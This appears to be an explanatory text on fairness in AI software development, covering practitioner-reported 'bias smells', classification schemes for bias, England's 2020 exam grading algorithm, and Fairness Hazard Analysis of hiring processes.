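These are the views of volunteers at one company, so they don't show how common each obstacle is elsewhere. A language model did the first round of coding on the transcripts, and the researchers checked a random 20% of the quotations it extracted. The study also seems to overlap with the group's other interview studies, so it adds little independent support for them.

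The shortage of fairness testing tools is partly due to how hard many existing ones are to use. In *Bita*, Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) compare their own tool with 42 earlier ones and report that many existing tools have poor documentation, depend on other software that no longer works, or assume expert knowledge of machine learning. Most also handle only narrow kinds of problem, such as yes-or-no decisions.

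Bita is a chatbot that reviews test plans and suggests what to add. Given a plan for testing a sign-language translator, it pointed out that the plan included no older signers and no variation in signing speed. These suggestions are sensible, but Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the tool on examples and didn't measure whether it helps testers find more faults. A tester should treat its suggestions as a starting point, then ask people who sign what else is missing.

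A team with little time can start with the automated tests it already has. The leisure centre could give its made-up customers a wider range of names, ages and addresses in an afternoon. The delivery firm could add 50 pairs of applications and run them whenever someone changes the program. These pairs would catch only direct and fairly frequent discrimination, but repeating the test would take almost no effort. The firm could spend the time saved on the slower job of finding out which applicants can drive.

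## Warning signs practitioners report

Most fairness tests need working software, but developers sometimes notice signs of trouble much earlier. In 2026, de Souza Santos and colleagues named these signs "bias smells", after the "code smells" that programmers look for. Duplicated code, a typical code smell, may work perfectly, but a programmer who corrects one copy can easily forget the other. A bias smell is likewise a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that a system is unfair.

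### How the researchers collected the signs

The bias-smells study covers one software company, which has its headquarters in Brazil and about 1,200 employees. The researchers chose four of its AI projects:

- a phone-based translator for Brazilian Sign Language
- prediction models and "digital twins" (computer models of physical equipment) for a state-controlled oil and gas company
- an exploration of language models in education
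- a face-recognition system that finds the outline of a person's lips and guides a robot to apply lipstick, for people with motor or visual impairments.

Between June 1 and July 5, 2024, the researchers questioned 25 people who worked on these projects. Ten were data scientists, five were designers, four were testers, and the rest were programmers, researchers and a manager. Three answered in writing because their organisation didn't allow recorded interviews. The questions covered early signs of bias, as well as shortcuts that had later caused trouble.

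The researchers also followed two of the company's Slack groups, with 77 and 30 members, and read testing documents from the oil and gas project. But the paper quotes only one field note, about efficiency and AI's carbon footprint, and nothing from the documents, so the six smells rest almost entirely on what people said in interviews.

### Context oversimplification and dataset imbalance

Context oversimplification means building a system from a simplified version of the setting where people will use it. One participant described training a model on pictures of people against a plain background that contrasts with their skin and clothes. The model then doesn't work in a crowded shopping mall. Others mentioned controlled lighting, black-and-white images and data from a single culture. They recognised the problem by comparing the team's assumptions with the setting where the system would run.

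A simplification that is harmless in one project can cause harm in another. If the lipstick robot always lights the user's face the same way, it doesn't need training pictures taken at dusk. But a translator on a phone has to work wherever its user is, so it needs training data from more varied conditions.

Dataset imbalance means that the training data contain far fewer examples of some classes or groups than of others. A class is one of the categories a model chooses between, such as the sign for "water". The study treats classes and groups of people together, but shortages in the two have different effects. If the sign-language translator has few examples of the sign for a rare bird, everyone gets a poor translation of that word, whereas having few examples from left-handed signers may give those people poor translations of everything. A shortage in one class becomes a fairness problem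 when the class matters mainly to one group, as with signs that people use in only one region.

### Metrics inadequacies and the 90% model

Metrics inadequacies are measures that hide a model's failures. One participant warned that a team might be satisfied with 90% accuracy even though the model had got an entire class wrong.

Suppose a test has 900 video clips of one sign and 100 of another. A model that gets the first 900 right and the other 100 wrong is 90% accurate, but a program that ignored the video and always gave the more common sign would do just as well.

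The same thing can happen with groups of people. In the next example, 900 clips show right-handed signers and 100 show left-handed ones.

| Model | Right-handed clips correct | Left-handed clips correct | Overall accuracy | Average of the two groups' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy can't distinguish a model that is useless to left-handed people from one that works equally well for everyone.

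Averaging the groups' results exposes the problem here, but it works less well with many groups. A model that scores 100% for 19 groups and 0% for the twentieth still averages 95%, so the team should list each group's result separately.

### Ad hoc testing

Ad hoc testing means checking a system informally, without a plan. Participants mentioned signs such as test data with little variety, no fairness tests, and test data that closely resembles the training data. One participant said that if you test with the data you trained on, "it's memorization".

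If the same ten people signed in the training and test clips, a sign language translator may score well because it has learned how those ten people move, even when no clip appears in both sets. The team should keep some signers out of the training data and test on them.

Another participant said testers can easily overlook that a form is missing fields for social identification if the company has no diversity policy. Teams that know this may still test informally because they often lack the time, tools and expertise for fairness testing.

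### Two signs in the people who build the system

Individual diversity unawareness means developers treat all their users as if they were alike. Participants noticed it in data and requirements that didn't reflect the intended audience. They also mentioned labels, which depend on the personal perception of the engineer who assigns them. One participant worried that generative AI spreads "imperialistic knowledge". In an education project, for example, a language model might describe the colonisation of Brazil mainly from the Portuguese point of view, and developers who had never thought about Indigenous pupils might not notice.

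In a homogeneous team, the developers have similar backgrounds, including professional ones. Participants thought such teams were less likely to question their assumptions and would later need more effort to understand the people they had left out.

A team can have either of these two smells without the other. A team from five countries may not consider blind users, and a team of similar people may study its users carefully. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that the human signs can lead to the technical ones. For example, developers who imagine only one kind of user have little reason to collect pictures of anyone else.

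### Which types of bias the smells cover

The bias-smells study doesn't match its six signs to the eight types of bias. The matches in the table are inferences from the definitions, and the questions are suggestions.

| Smell | Question for the team | Closest types of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Context oversimplification | Where will people use this that our data don't cover? | Training, design |
| Dataset imbalance | How many examples do we have from each group, and how well does the model do on them? | Training |
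| Metrics inadequacies | Which group could the model fail completely without much change in our main figure? | Testing, and model if training optimises the same figure |
| Ad hoc testing | Could a new colleague repeat our fairness tests from what we wrote down? | Testing |
| Individual diversity unawareness | Which kinds of users have we never spoken to or watched? | Cognitive, design |
| Homogeneous team composition | Whose experience do we lack, and who outside the team has it? | Social, cognitive |

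None of the smells is specifically about historical or requirements bias. This is surprising, because the interviewers named all eight types and asked participants whether they had seen them.

The choice of projects may explain part of the gap. Historical bias is easiest to find where a system learns from past decisions about people, as in hiring or lending. The sign-language team recorded its own videos, and the oil and gas models concerned industrial processes, so neither project is an obvious place to look for it.

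The interviews also left little time for the question, since they lasted 17 to 35 minutes and had six main questions. If each question got equal time, participants had at most about 45 seconds for each type of bias. The published interview guide lists the types without definitions, so some participants may not have known what "historical bias" meant.

The list of smells has no separate entry for requirements bias, but the interviews contain signs of it. The researchers used a form without suitable identity fields to illustrate ad hoc testing, though the problem may well come from an incomplete requirement. They also mention unrepresentative requirements under individual diversity unawareness. Someone else could have sorted the same interviews differently and identified a requirements smell.

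It is also possible that practitioners rarely notice these two types. A model that reproduces past discrimination matches its data, and if nobody wrote down a need, there is nothing to inspect. A team that uses the six smells as a checklist should add its own questions about who made the recorded decisions and whose needs are missing. A structured hazard analysis can help.

### How the same teams spotted and handled bias

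De Souza Santos and colleagues had already reported in 2024 on how practitioners at the company found bias. They describe four ways:

- The model's output didn't match reality.
- The model worked better for some groups than for others. One participant said the team realised the importance of diversity when "our model only recognized actions performed by white people".
- The training data were skewed or unrepresentative.
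- The model behaved inconsistently across test scenarios.

A team can examine only the training data before it has a model to run, but one participant's team looked into the data because its model's outcomes were repeatedly skewed. The bias smells are more useful early, because a team can ask who its users are before it has collected any data. Participants in the bias-smells study mentioned having to re-evaluate, adjust or retrain models later to deal with bias they had overlooked.

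The 2024 paper also reports that the teams responded to bias by collecting more varied data, retraining models, bringing in people from different backgrounds and reviewing ethical questions. One participant described the work after a problem surfaced as crisis management, which included telling people that the solution was still in development. When the team went back to the research literature to look for a better model, the client would often ask, "Okay, but what about the software?"

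The six smells don't include pressure to deliver, although it is easy to observe. A team could look for fairness tasks that it has postponed for several releases in a row.

### Three papers from one set of interviews

The paper on team diversity by de Souza Santos and colleagues has the same projects, interview dates and table of participants as the bias-smells study. The 2024 paper counts three fewer people, most likely because it leaves out those who answered in writing.

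Some quotations also recur in slightly different translations. Participant 13 in the bias-smells study says that people from various backgrounds and "different niches" can expand a team's possibilities, and participant 17 in the team-diversity paper says this in nearly the same words.

Agreement among the three papers therefore doesn't confirm their findings. If two of them report that practitioners worried about unbalanced data, both reports may come from the same person.

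The team-diversity paper gives inconsistent figures for its interviews. It reports that they lasted 23 to 42 minutes and produced 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings, but 22 recorded interviews of at least 23 minutes would total more than eight hours. This doesn't invalidate what participants said, but it is a reason not to rely on the finer details.

### What people at other organisations report

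Some of the smells also appear in the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, where fairness concerns often arose early from unbalanced data, labelling problems and gaps in data coverage. Some participants confused fairness with accuracy, and they might well have trusted the 90% model. De Souza Santos is also an author of this study, but its participants came from several organisations.

Boufaied and colleagues also summarise a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, who conducted interviews and surveyed 267 machine-learning practitioners. Researchers had concentrated on correcting algorithms, while the practitioners cared more about collecting data and about checking systems when they had little demographic information. This further supports treating data problems as a common concern, though it doesn't support the exact list of six.

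*Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation by Malone-Gawu (2025), draws on interviews with practitioners, most of whom worked in North America. Its first theme is that AI systems inherit bias from history. One practitioner said, "When you feed a system human history, you're also feeding it human prejudice." Another described an image generator that kept producing the same look even when the prompt asked for variety. Participants also blamed employers who rewarded speed over ethical reflection.

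Practitioners can therefore recognise historical bias. But Malone-Gawu asked about the root causes of bias, whereas the Brazilian study asked about signs of it, and the dissertation used a theory focused on race, gender and power. Either the question or the theory could have made history more prominent. The sample was also small, and the dissertation gives its size as nine, ten or eleven in different places.

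### Whether the signs predict unfairness

None of the three papers on the Brazilian projects compares the warning signs with measured unfairness. To do this, researchers would have to record the signs in many projects, test the finished systems on different groups, and check whether projects with more signs produced less fair systems. This would also show how often a sign is a false alarm.

Other researchers have tested some warning signs in data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets and measured the effect on the resulting models. In some runs they removed members of a disadvantaged group. In others they kept everyone but changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged.

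The table shows five of their eight comparisons. Each figure is the gap between the two groups' true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Prediction and groups | Original data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of its positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| Disease in chest images, men and women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| No reoffending, White and Black people | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 |
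| Employment, White people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

Removing most of a group from the data usually made little difference. In the income data, changing a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Wrong labels did the most damage in datasets where other information revealed which group people belonged to, because the model could then learn to treat the groups differently.

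These results weaken the case for treating dataset imbalance alone as a warning sign. They also point to a gap in the practitioners' list, which mentions labels only in passing. A team that finds few women in its data and adds more could make its system more biased if the new records have biased labels.

However, the experiment doesn't show that representation is unimportant. People with dark skin made up only 14% of the original skin-condition data, so removing them couldn't show what effect a much larger number would have had. The original labels may also have been biased, and the test data contained the same labels. A team also still needs enough people from each group in its test data, or it won't see the gap.

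In *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*, Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022) applied four measures of balance to training data and found that they detected unfair output. But the level of imbalance that counted as risky depended heavily on the measure, so a team can't adopt a universal cutoff.

Signs based on more than group size may work better. *Uncovering Fairness through Data Complexity as an Early Indicator* (2025) compares how complex the data are for privileged and unprivileged groups. Some of these differences were consistently related to fairness measures, and the researchers also applied their rules to 30 real datasets. Dai et al. (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, found that a dataset's general characteristics can give an early indication of risk with little effort. Neither method helps when a system has no training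 data or can detect that a team never spoke to its users.

### Whether diverse teams find more bias

Homogeneous team composition is the most disputed of the six smells. The team-diversity paper describes six ways participants thought a diverse team helps.

| Role of diversity | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|
| More perspectives for spotting bias | A deaf team member's presence led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product |
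| Empathy | Working with people from other backgrounds made developers question a system's default behaviour |
| Noticing systemic discrimination | A participant said teams without racial diversity may be slow to notice that computer vision works badly for dark-skinned people |
| Fairer decisions | Early planning to include people with reduced mobility led to a fairer training set |
| Expertise for complex problems | A team revised its data to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin |
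| A safeguard throughout the project | Fairness reviews had more substance when people with different experiences took part |

The researchers connect these roles to all eight types of bias, including historical and requirements bias. They made most of these connections themselves by comparing the interviews with earlier literature.

The evidence for the roles is weak. De Souza Santos and colleagues didn't compare the diverse teams with similar but less diverse teams, or count the problems each found. They acknowledge that participants, who weren't anonymous to the interviewers, may have given socially acceptable answers. None reported conflict or other drawbacks of diversity, although earlier research has found both. Twenty of the 25 participants were White and one was Black, so the interviews contain little direct experience of being the only Black person on a team.

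The best independent evidence is an experiment on predicting mathematical ability, in which Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment provides little evidence about those groups.

Diversity did have one advantage in that experiment, because averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more error than averaging those of two men. If each program's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is:

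σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Suppose each program's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging two programs reduces this to about 9.5 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to about 8.7 if the correlation is 0.5. The correlations are invented, but the example shows why it helps to combine people who make different mistakes.

Averaging can improve accuracy, but it doesn't remove or reveal an error that both programs share. If flawed data lead both to underestimate women by three points, the average will also be three points too low.

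The findings from the interviews and the experiment may both be correct, because they concern different work. The engineers in the experiment worked separately on a task the researchers had already defined, while the deaf colleague in Brazil could influence what the team built and how people would use it. That colleague also knew things about the product's users that the others didn't, whereas being a woman gives an engineer no special knowledge of how to correct a flawed sample. The experiment by Magalhães and colleagues with pairs of students found a difference in how the students ranked requirements. This fits the explanation, but the experiment was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

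A team should therefore ask which experience its product needs, not only how varied its members are. The sign-language project needs deaf people who can change its plans, and one deaf colleague can't represent older signers or those from another region. If the team can't hire people with the right experience, it can pay people who have it to review its requirements and try early versions. It should still test the finished translator on each group, because a varied team can miss the same faults as any other team.

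## Assigning a problem to a type

A team that has found a problem may still disagree about which of the eight types of bias it is, partly because the list sorts causes in three ways. "Cognitive", "social" and "historical" refer to the source of a bias. "Requirements", "design" and "testing" refer to the stage of the project where something went wrong. "Training" and "model" refer to what has the fault, either the data or the model.

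Every fault has a source, a stage and an artefact, so several labels can be correct. For example, a developer might assume that wheelchair users don't want a fitness app. The team then designs the app to measure only steps, and collects training data only from people who walk. This is cognitive bias, design bias and training bias, and choosing one label won't help the team fix the app.

### Several labels for one study

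In their 2024 review, de Souza Santos and colleagues gave 29 of the 39 studies one cause of bias, seven studies more than one, and three studies none. The studies numbered FAIR01 and FAIR13 both appear under cognitive and design bias. FAIR01 also appears under historical and requirements bias, and FAIR13 under social and training bias. Six of the seven studies with more than one cause include design bias. Both studies listed under social bias are also listed under training bias.

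The review labelled whole papers, so a paper with four labels may discuss four separate faults. But a single fault can also fit more than one definition. If a company trains a model on hiring records that favour men, the records fit the definitions of both training bias and historical bias.

### Rival classifications

Other researchers have divided the subject differently. Friedman and Nissenbaum's classification from 1996, which Simon and colleagues summarise, applies to any computer system. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) follows the steps of a machine-learning project. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues wrote *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) for the US standards agency NIST, which published it as SP 1270. Nepomuceno and Petrillo devised three groups for sorting research papers.

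| Scheme | Categories | Good for | Bias that arises after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing, technical, emergent | Any software, with or without machine learning | Emergent bias |
| Suresh and Guttag | Historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, learning, evaluation, deployment | Choosing a remedy for a machine-learning system | Deployment bias |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Systemic, statistical and computational, human | Getting an organisation to look beyond its data and code | Several narrower types, including emergent and deployment bias |
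| Nepomuceno and Petrillo | User, data, model | Sorting many papers quickly | No category |
| The eight types | Cognitive, design, historical, model, requirements, social, testing, training | Checking each stage up to release | No category |

Some of these names are misleading. Nepomuceno and Petrillo's "user bias" comes mainly from the people who make the software, such as those who gather requirements or design the interface. Friedman and Nissenbaum's "pre-existing bias" includes the prejudices of both individual designers and society, which the eight-type list separates into cognitive bias and social bias.

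Suresh and Guttag's scheme is the most useful for choosing a remedy. They describe a project as a chain of functions, which can be simplified to:

population → s → sample → r, t → recorded data → f → prediction → h → decision

Historical bias is already in the population. Representation bias comes from s, which selects people for the sample, or from a badly chosen population. Measurement bias comes from r or t, which turn people's characteristics and outcomes into recorded features and labels. Aggregation and learning bias affect f, the trained model. Evaluation bias affects the test data or k, the function that calculates how well the model performs. Deployment bias affects h, which is whatever turns a prediction into a decision.

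A remedy has to change the part of the chain that causes the problem. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, which changes the sampling (s), and the model improves. A colleague whose model underrates women applying for jobs also adds more women to the data, but his model doesn't improve because its labels are ratings that people gave to applicants, so the fault is in the labeling (t).

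Even in this scheme, a fault can fit more than one category, and Suresh and Guttag call the categories "not mutually exclusive". An earlier version of *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* had only six categories and didn't include learning bias. Suresh and Guttag deliberately left out a checklist of remedies because it might suggest that a complete set of solutions exists.

### The same label with different meanings

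A label can also mean different things in different schemes. Suppose a bank trains a model on its own past loan decisions. Dignum and Bensch, in *Bias in Machine Learning*, would call any prejudice in those decisions historical bias. They would call it annotator bias if the bank instead paid people to mark old applications "approve" or "reject" for the training data. Suresh and Guttag would probably call both cases measurement bias, because a person's judgement stands in for whether the applicant deserved a loan. Schwartz and colleagues use "historical bias" as another name for systemic bias, a category that also covers buildings and services that disabled people can't easily use.

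The term "model bias" is even more confusing. In the eight-type list it is a cause of unfairness, but Dignum and Bensch use it for unfairness seen in a finished model, whatever the cause. Under their definition, a model whose only fault is bad training data has model bias.

This may partly explain why 64 of the 95 papers in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's study concern model bias, while only 13 concern user bias. They define model bias as a cause, but their tables put 36 of the 38 papers on testing in this group. A test can show that a model treats people unfairly without showing whether the model or its data is at fault. Thirteen papers are in more than one group, and four are in all three.

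A reviewer who uses one of these labels should say which scheme it comes from.

### What the shorter list leaves out

The seven-type list omits model bias, and neither it nor the eight-type list has a category for bias that arises after release. Suppose a hospital builds a program that predicts how long patients will stay, to plan how many beds it needs. The predictions are accurate for every group. A year later, managers start using them to decide whom to admit, and turn away disabled patients because they tend to stay longer. The requirements, data, model and tests were adequate for planning beds, but the new use is unfair.

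Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias, a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and how people use it. Their real-world example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Courts may use its scores to help set the length of a sentence, although the software wasn't built for that.

Calling the hospital's problem requirements bias is reasonable if the team could have foreseen that people would use the predictions for admissions, because it could then have prohibited that use in the requirements. But software can also become unfair because its users or society's values change, and a team can't write a requirement for every change in advance. Friedman and Nissenbaum's term "emergent bias" covers these cases.

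Researchers have also paid less attention to this period. Only seven of the 95 papers that Nepomuceno and Petrillo classified concern deployment, and nine concern maintenance. Another of their tables lists 34 papers under monitoring and retraining, but 30 of those are also among the papers on testing. Simon and colleagues raise a related concern, that research on fair machine learning concentrates on pre-existing bias and neglects technical and emergent bias.

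### England's 2020 exam grades

England's 2020 exam grades show how hard it can be to label a real system. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A levels, which universities use to select students. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) describes how teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have got and ranked the students in each subject.

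A statistical model then predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject. It used the school's past results in that subject, adjusted for any difference in earlier attainment between the 2020 students and previous ones. The teachers' rankings helped determine which students' grades went up or down. Ofqual set the rules for this calculation, which did not use machine learning.

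Suppose 20 students at a school were taking chemistry, and their earlier results were about as good as those of previous students. If 10% of the previous students had got an A and none had got the top grade, A*, the model would predict two As and no A*s. The teacher might think five students deserved an A, but those ranked third, fourth and fifth would get a lower grade.

In England, the method lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments by one or more grades, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. It "did not command public confidence", according to Ofqual's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021). Ofqual decided that students would receive their teachers' grades unless the calculated grade was higher, and on 20 August it published guidance for schools and families, *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level* (2020). Scotland, Wales and Northern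 Ireland had used broadly similar methods, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*.

### Labels for the contested decisions

Using schools' past results is the clearest case of historical bias, because an outstanding student could lose marks if earlier students at the same school had done poorly. It may also be social bias, since poverty and differences in schools' resources affect those results. But Ofqual had a good reason to use them. Some schools' teachers had graded more generously than others, so accepting every teacher's grade would have put students with stricter teachers at a disadvantage.

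The aim of limiting grade inflation belongs under requirements bias, if it was a bias at all. The government wanted the distribution of grades to be similar to that of other years. Without adjustment, A* grades would have risen from 7.7% of A-level grades in 2019 to 13.9%, and grades of B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Employers and universities compare students from different years, so it was reasonable to want stable grades. The objection is that the government put this aim above individual students' interest in getting the grades they deserved.

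How to adjust each school's grades was a design decision separate from the aim. Ofqual could have lowered grades by the same amount everywhere, but that would have penalized schools whose teachers had given realistic grades.

The treatment of small classes could be either design bias or model bias. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past entries, the calculation gave more weight to the teacher's grades. Ofqual correctly explained that no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups. But teachers' grades tended to be optimistic, so students in small classes were more likely to benefit. This would favour schools with unusually small classes, most obviously private schools.

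It is less clear that the checks involved testing bias. According to the 2024 review, cases of testing bias lack a fairness-focused testing strategy. The contents of Ofqual's full report list separate analyses of the effects on different schools and different groups of students, so Ofqual did have such a strategy. It found no evidence that its process had "introduced bias".

The tests still had weaknesses. Using 2019 data, Ofqual found that in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade. By this measure, a B counts as an accurate prediction for a student who should have got an A, although that student could lose a university place as a result. The figures also leave out schools with fewer than 10 entries in a subject, where predictions were hardest.

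Comparing groups such as boys and girls also can't reveal every unfair result. A strong student at a school with poor past results may be graded too low even if the average grades for both sexes are right. To find this problem, Ofqual would have had to compare students of similar ability at different schools, which is a test of individual fairness.

The eventual solution let students keep their teachers' grades, which gave those with generous teachers an advantage over those with strict ones.

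### A record with four fields

A team can avoid many arguments about labels by recording four things about each finding:

- **Source:** the attitude, social condition, old record or technical limit behind the problem, if anyone knows it.
- **Stage of entry:** when the problem entered the project, including after release.
- **Artefact to change:** the requirement, dataset, formula, screen, test or rule for using the system that needs correcting.
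- **Where someone could have caught it:** the earliest practical check that would have exposed the problem.

The table applies this record to the exam grades. Some entries are matters of judgement, and the suggested checks are only examples.

| Finding | Source | Stage of entry | Artefact to change | Where someone could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor past results at a school can lower a strong student's grade | Old results, and perhaps social inequality | Design | The formula for predicting a school's grades | Design review, by following a strong student at such a school through the calculation |
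| Stable national results take priority over individual grades (disputed) | Government policy | Requirements | The system's aims and their order of priority | Requirements review with students and teachers |
| Students in small classes benefit more from optimistic grades | Too few results for a reliable prediction | Design | The rule for small classes | Testing, by comparing results by class size |
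| Accuracy figures omit small entries and accept errors of one grade | Unknown | Testing | The accuracy measure and test data | Review of the test plan |

The last two fields are often the most useful because they show which artefact to repair and which missed check could help the team avoid a similar problem next time. The source can be hard to prove, but the team can usually repair the fault while that field is still marked "unknown".

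A problem often enters a project at one stage and should have been caught at another. In the US health-care algorithm that used costs to measure patients' needs, the problem entered when someone chose cost as the target. Reviewers could have questioned that choice before development, and testers could have caught it later by comparing patients' costs with how ill they were. If a record lists only one stage, readers might blame the testers for a decision they didn't make, or overlook the test they should have run.

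The record also covers problems that the eight types leave out. For the hospital's bed predictions, the stage of entry is "after release" and the artefact is the rule about who may use the predictions and for what. Someone could have caught the problem by reviewing the new use before it began.

If one finding needs two repairs, the team should split it into two rows. In the fitness app, measuring wheelchair movement requires a design change, and training the model to recognise it requires new data. If the team used a single row and closed it after the design change, the model's fault could be left unrepaired.

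Sometimes a manager or a form will still require one of the eight types. The team should then choose the type that best describes what it has to change, because that helps the next person most. Biased hiring records would go under training bias if the team can correct the labels in the data. If an old rule in the code causes the problem, "historical bias" would be clearer.

### Whether reviewers choose the same label

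The 2024 review has limited evidence on this question. Three researchers each extracted information from a third of the studies, and a fourth researcher independently did the same for a random sample. They disagreed about two papers. But de Souza Santos and colleagues don't give the sample size or a measure of agreement, and the disagreements may have concerned something other than the type of bias. People who design a set of categories together may also agree more often than reviewers who are new to it.

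The two researchers who sorted cognitive biases into families for Mohanani and colleagues often disagreed. Those families differ from the eight types, so this doesn't show how often reviewers would agree about the types, but it is a good reason to check.

A team can do this by having two people label the same findings separately. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who often use the same label will agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

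κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers label 50 findings. Each labels 70% of them "training bias" and the rest "design bias", and they agree on 35 findings, or 70%. They would be expected to agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

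The four-field record needs the same check, because reviewers may also disagree about its fields. The team can calculate kappa for each field and then discuss the findings on which the reviewers differed. If the reviewers agree about what to change but not about the source, the repair can go ahead. If they disagree about what to change, they need to look at the fault again before anyone starts work on it.

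## Reviewing a whole project for bias

To find faults across a whole project, a team has to go through it step by step, including the steps that people do without software. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) criticises existing hazard analyses for AI because they examine components such as models and datasets separately and ignore how these work together. For example, a slight bias in a ranking program will have a large effect if recruiters read only the first ten applications on its list.

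Fairness Hazard Analysis is a method for reviewing a whole process for fairness hazards. A fairness hazard is a condition at some step that could lead to unfair treatment, such as a job advertisement that asks for someone "young and dynamic". *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement* (Broccia, Lelii et al., 2026) adapts the method from preliminary hazard analysis, which safety engineers use to look for dangers before a detailed design exists.

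### The four steps and the risk matrix

1. Define the process. The team draws a diagram of the activities, decisions, people and software involved, and of the information that passes between them.
2. Identify hazards. Analysts examine each step and ask how unfair treatment could arise there. The eight types of bias serve as prompts, and the warning signs that practitioners report can be added to them.
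3. Assess each hazard. The analysts describe its consequences, work out which later decisions it could affect, and rate its impact and likelihood.
4. Plan mitigations. For each hazard, the team changes the process to prevent the unfair outcome, detect it or make up for it.

Impact has five levels. "None" means a difference in treatment is intentional and justified. "Low" covers minor unfairness to a few people, "moderate" covers a disadvantage that may influence some decisions, and "high" covers a substantial effect on people's treatment or opportunities. "Critical" means structural unfairness that may break the law or the organisation's own rules.

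Likelihood ranges from "rare", meaning the hazard would occur only in exceptional circumstances, to "systemic", meaning it is built into the process and will recur until someone changes the process. A matrix in the later case study by Broccia and colleagues combines the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Likelihood | Impact: none | Impact: low | Impact: moderate | Impact: high | Impact: critical |
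|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | None | Low | Medium | Medium–high | High |
| Likely | None | Medium | Medium–high | High | High |
| Systemic | None | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

Moving up one level in likelihood or impact usually raises the risk by one level. But high and critical impact get different ratings only when the likelihood is "possible". A rare hazard with critical impact is rated medium, the same as minor unfairness that happens regularly. A team should therefore list possible breaches of the law separately, whatever their rating.

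### One hazard from start to finish

The first paper applies the method to a made-up hiring process, and one of its hazards concerns foreign degrees.

In step 1, the analysts divided the process into four parts. A program extracts facts from applicants' CVs and the job description, and an AI system uses them to rank the applicants. A recruiter then reads the ranking and the original CVs and decides whom to interview. The fourth part keeps a log.

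In step 2, the analysts noticed that the extraction program might not recognise foreign degrees and might read only part of a CV with an unusual layout. They attributed these risks to training bias and requirements bias.

In step 3, they noted that the missing facts would affect both the AI ranking and the recruiter's choice, so the employer could overlook good applicants. They rated the impact high and the likelihood "likely", which makes the risk high. The recruiter could still spot a foreign degree in the original CV, but the list of hazards also includes recruiters relying too much on the ranking.

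Step 4 added a check, before the extraction program runs, that makes applicants submit their details in a fixed format. This should stop the program from skipping parts of a CV. However, it could create a new hazard if the form lists only domestic universities. The method requires the team to analyse the changed process again from step 2, which should catch this. The team could also submit pairs of made-up CVs that differ only in whether an equivalent degree is domestic or foreign.

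Some of the paper's other mitigations look weaker. For example, the analysts would instruct the ranking system to disregard historical imbalances so that it does not repeat past inequality. A language model may not follow such an instruction reliably, so the team would need to compare its rankings before and after adding it.

The ratings are also uncertain. The first paper gives the hazard of exclusionary job descriptions a moderate impact, a likelihood of "possible" and a medium–high risk, but in the later matrix the same two ratings produce a medium risk. Broccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the scales or tested whether the ratings are reliable. A team can make its own ratings more consistent by first agreeing what each one means, such as counting a hazard as "likely" if it would affect at least one application in ten. Two people should then rate each hazard separately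 before discussing it.

### Trials on hiring processes

Three of the first paper's authors found eight hazards in the made-up process and attributed each one to two types of bias. All eight types appear at least once.

They then presented the method and the example to twelve academics in two focus groups, each lasting two hours. Seven had little or no expertise in fairness. The academics found the method clear and liked that it covered people as well as AI. They also said that the ratings were subjective, and one asked, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?" The academics discussed a finished analysis and didn't carry one out, so the trial didn't test how well they could find hazards themselves.

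For the later case study, the researchers analysed recruitment at two real organisations. They interviewed staff for two hours, drew a diagram of the process and asked the same staff to correct a written description of it. Two analysts then marked hazards on separate printed copies of the diagram and compared their results.

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Type | International machinery maker, about 2,000 staff | School of a Swiss university, about 150 staff |
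| Staff who took part | 1 | 2 |
| Activities and decision points | 45 | 70 |
| Hazards | 15 | 14 |
| Share of process elements affected | About 27% | About 17% |
| Hazards found by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards found by only one analyst | 2 by one, 6 by the other | 3 by one, 5 by the other |

The two percentages don't show that Organisation A's process was less fair. If "process elements" means activities and decision points, both figures come to about 12 elements, and the percentages differ because Organisation B has a longer process.

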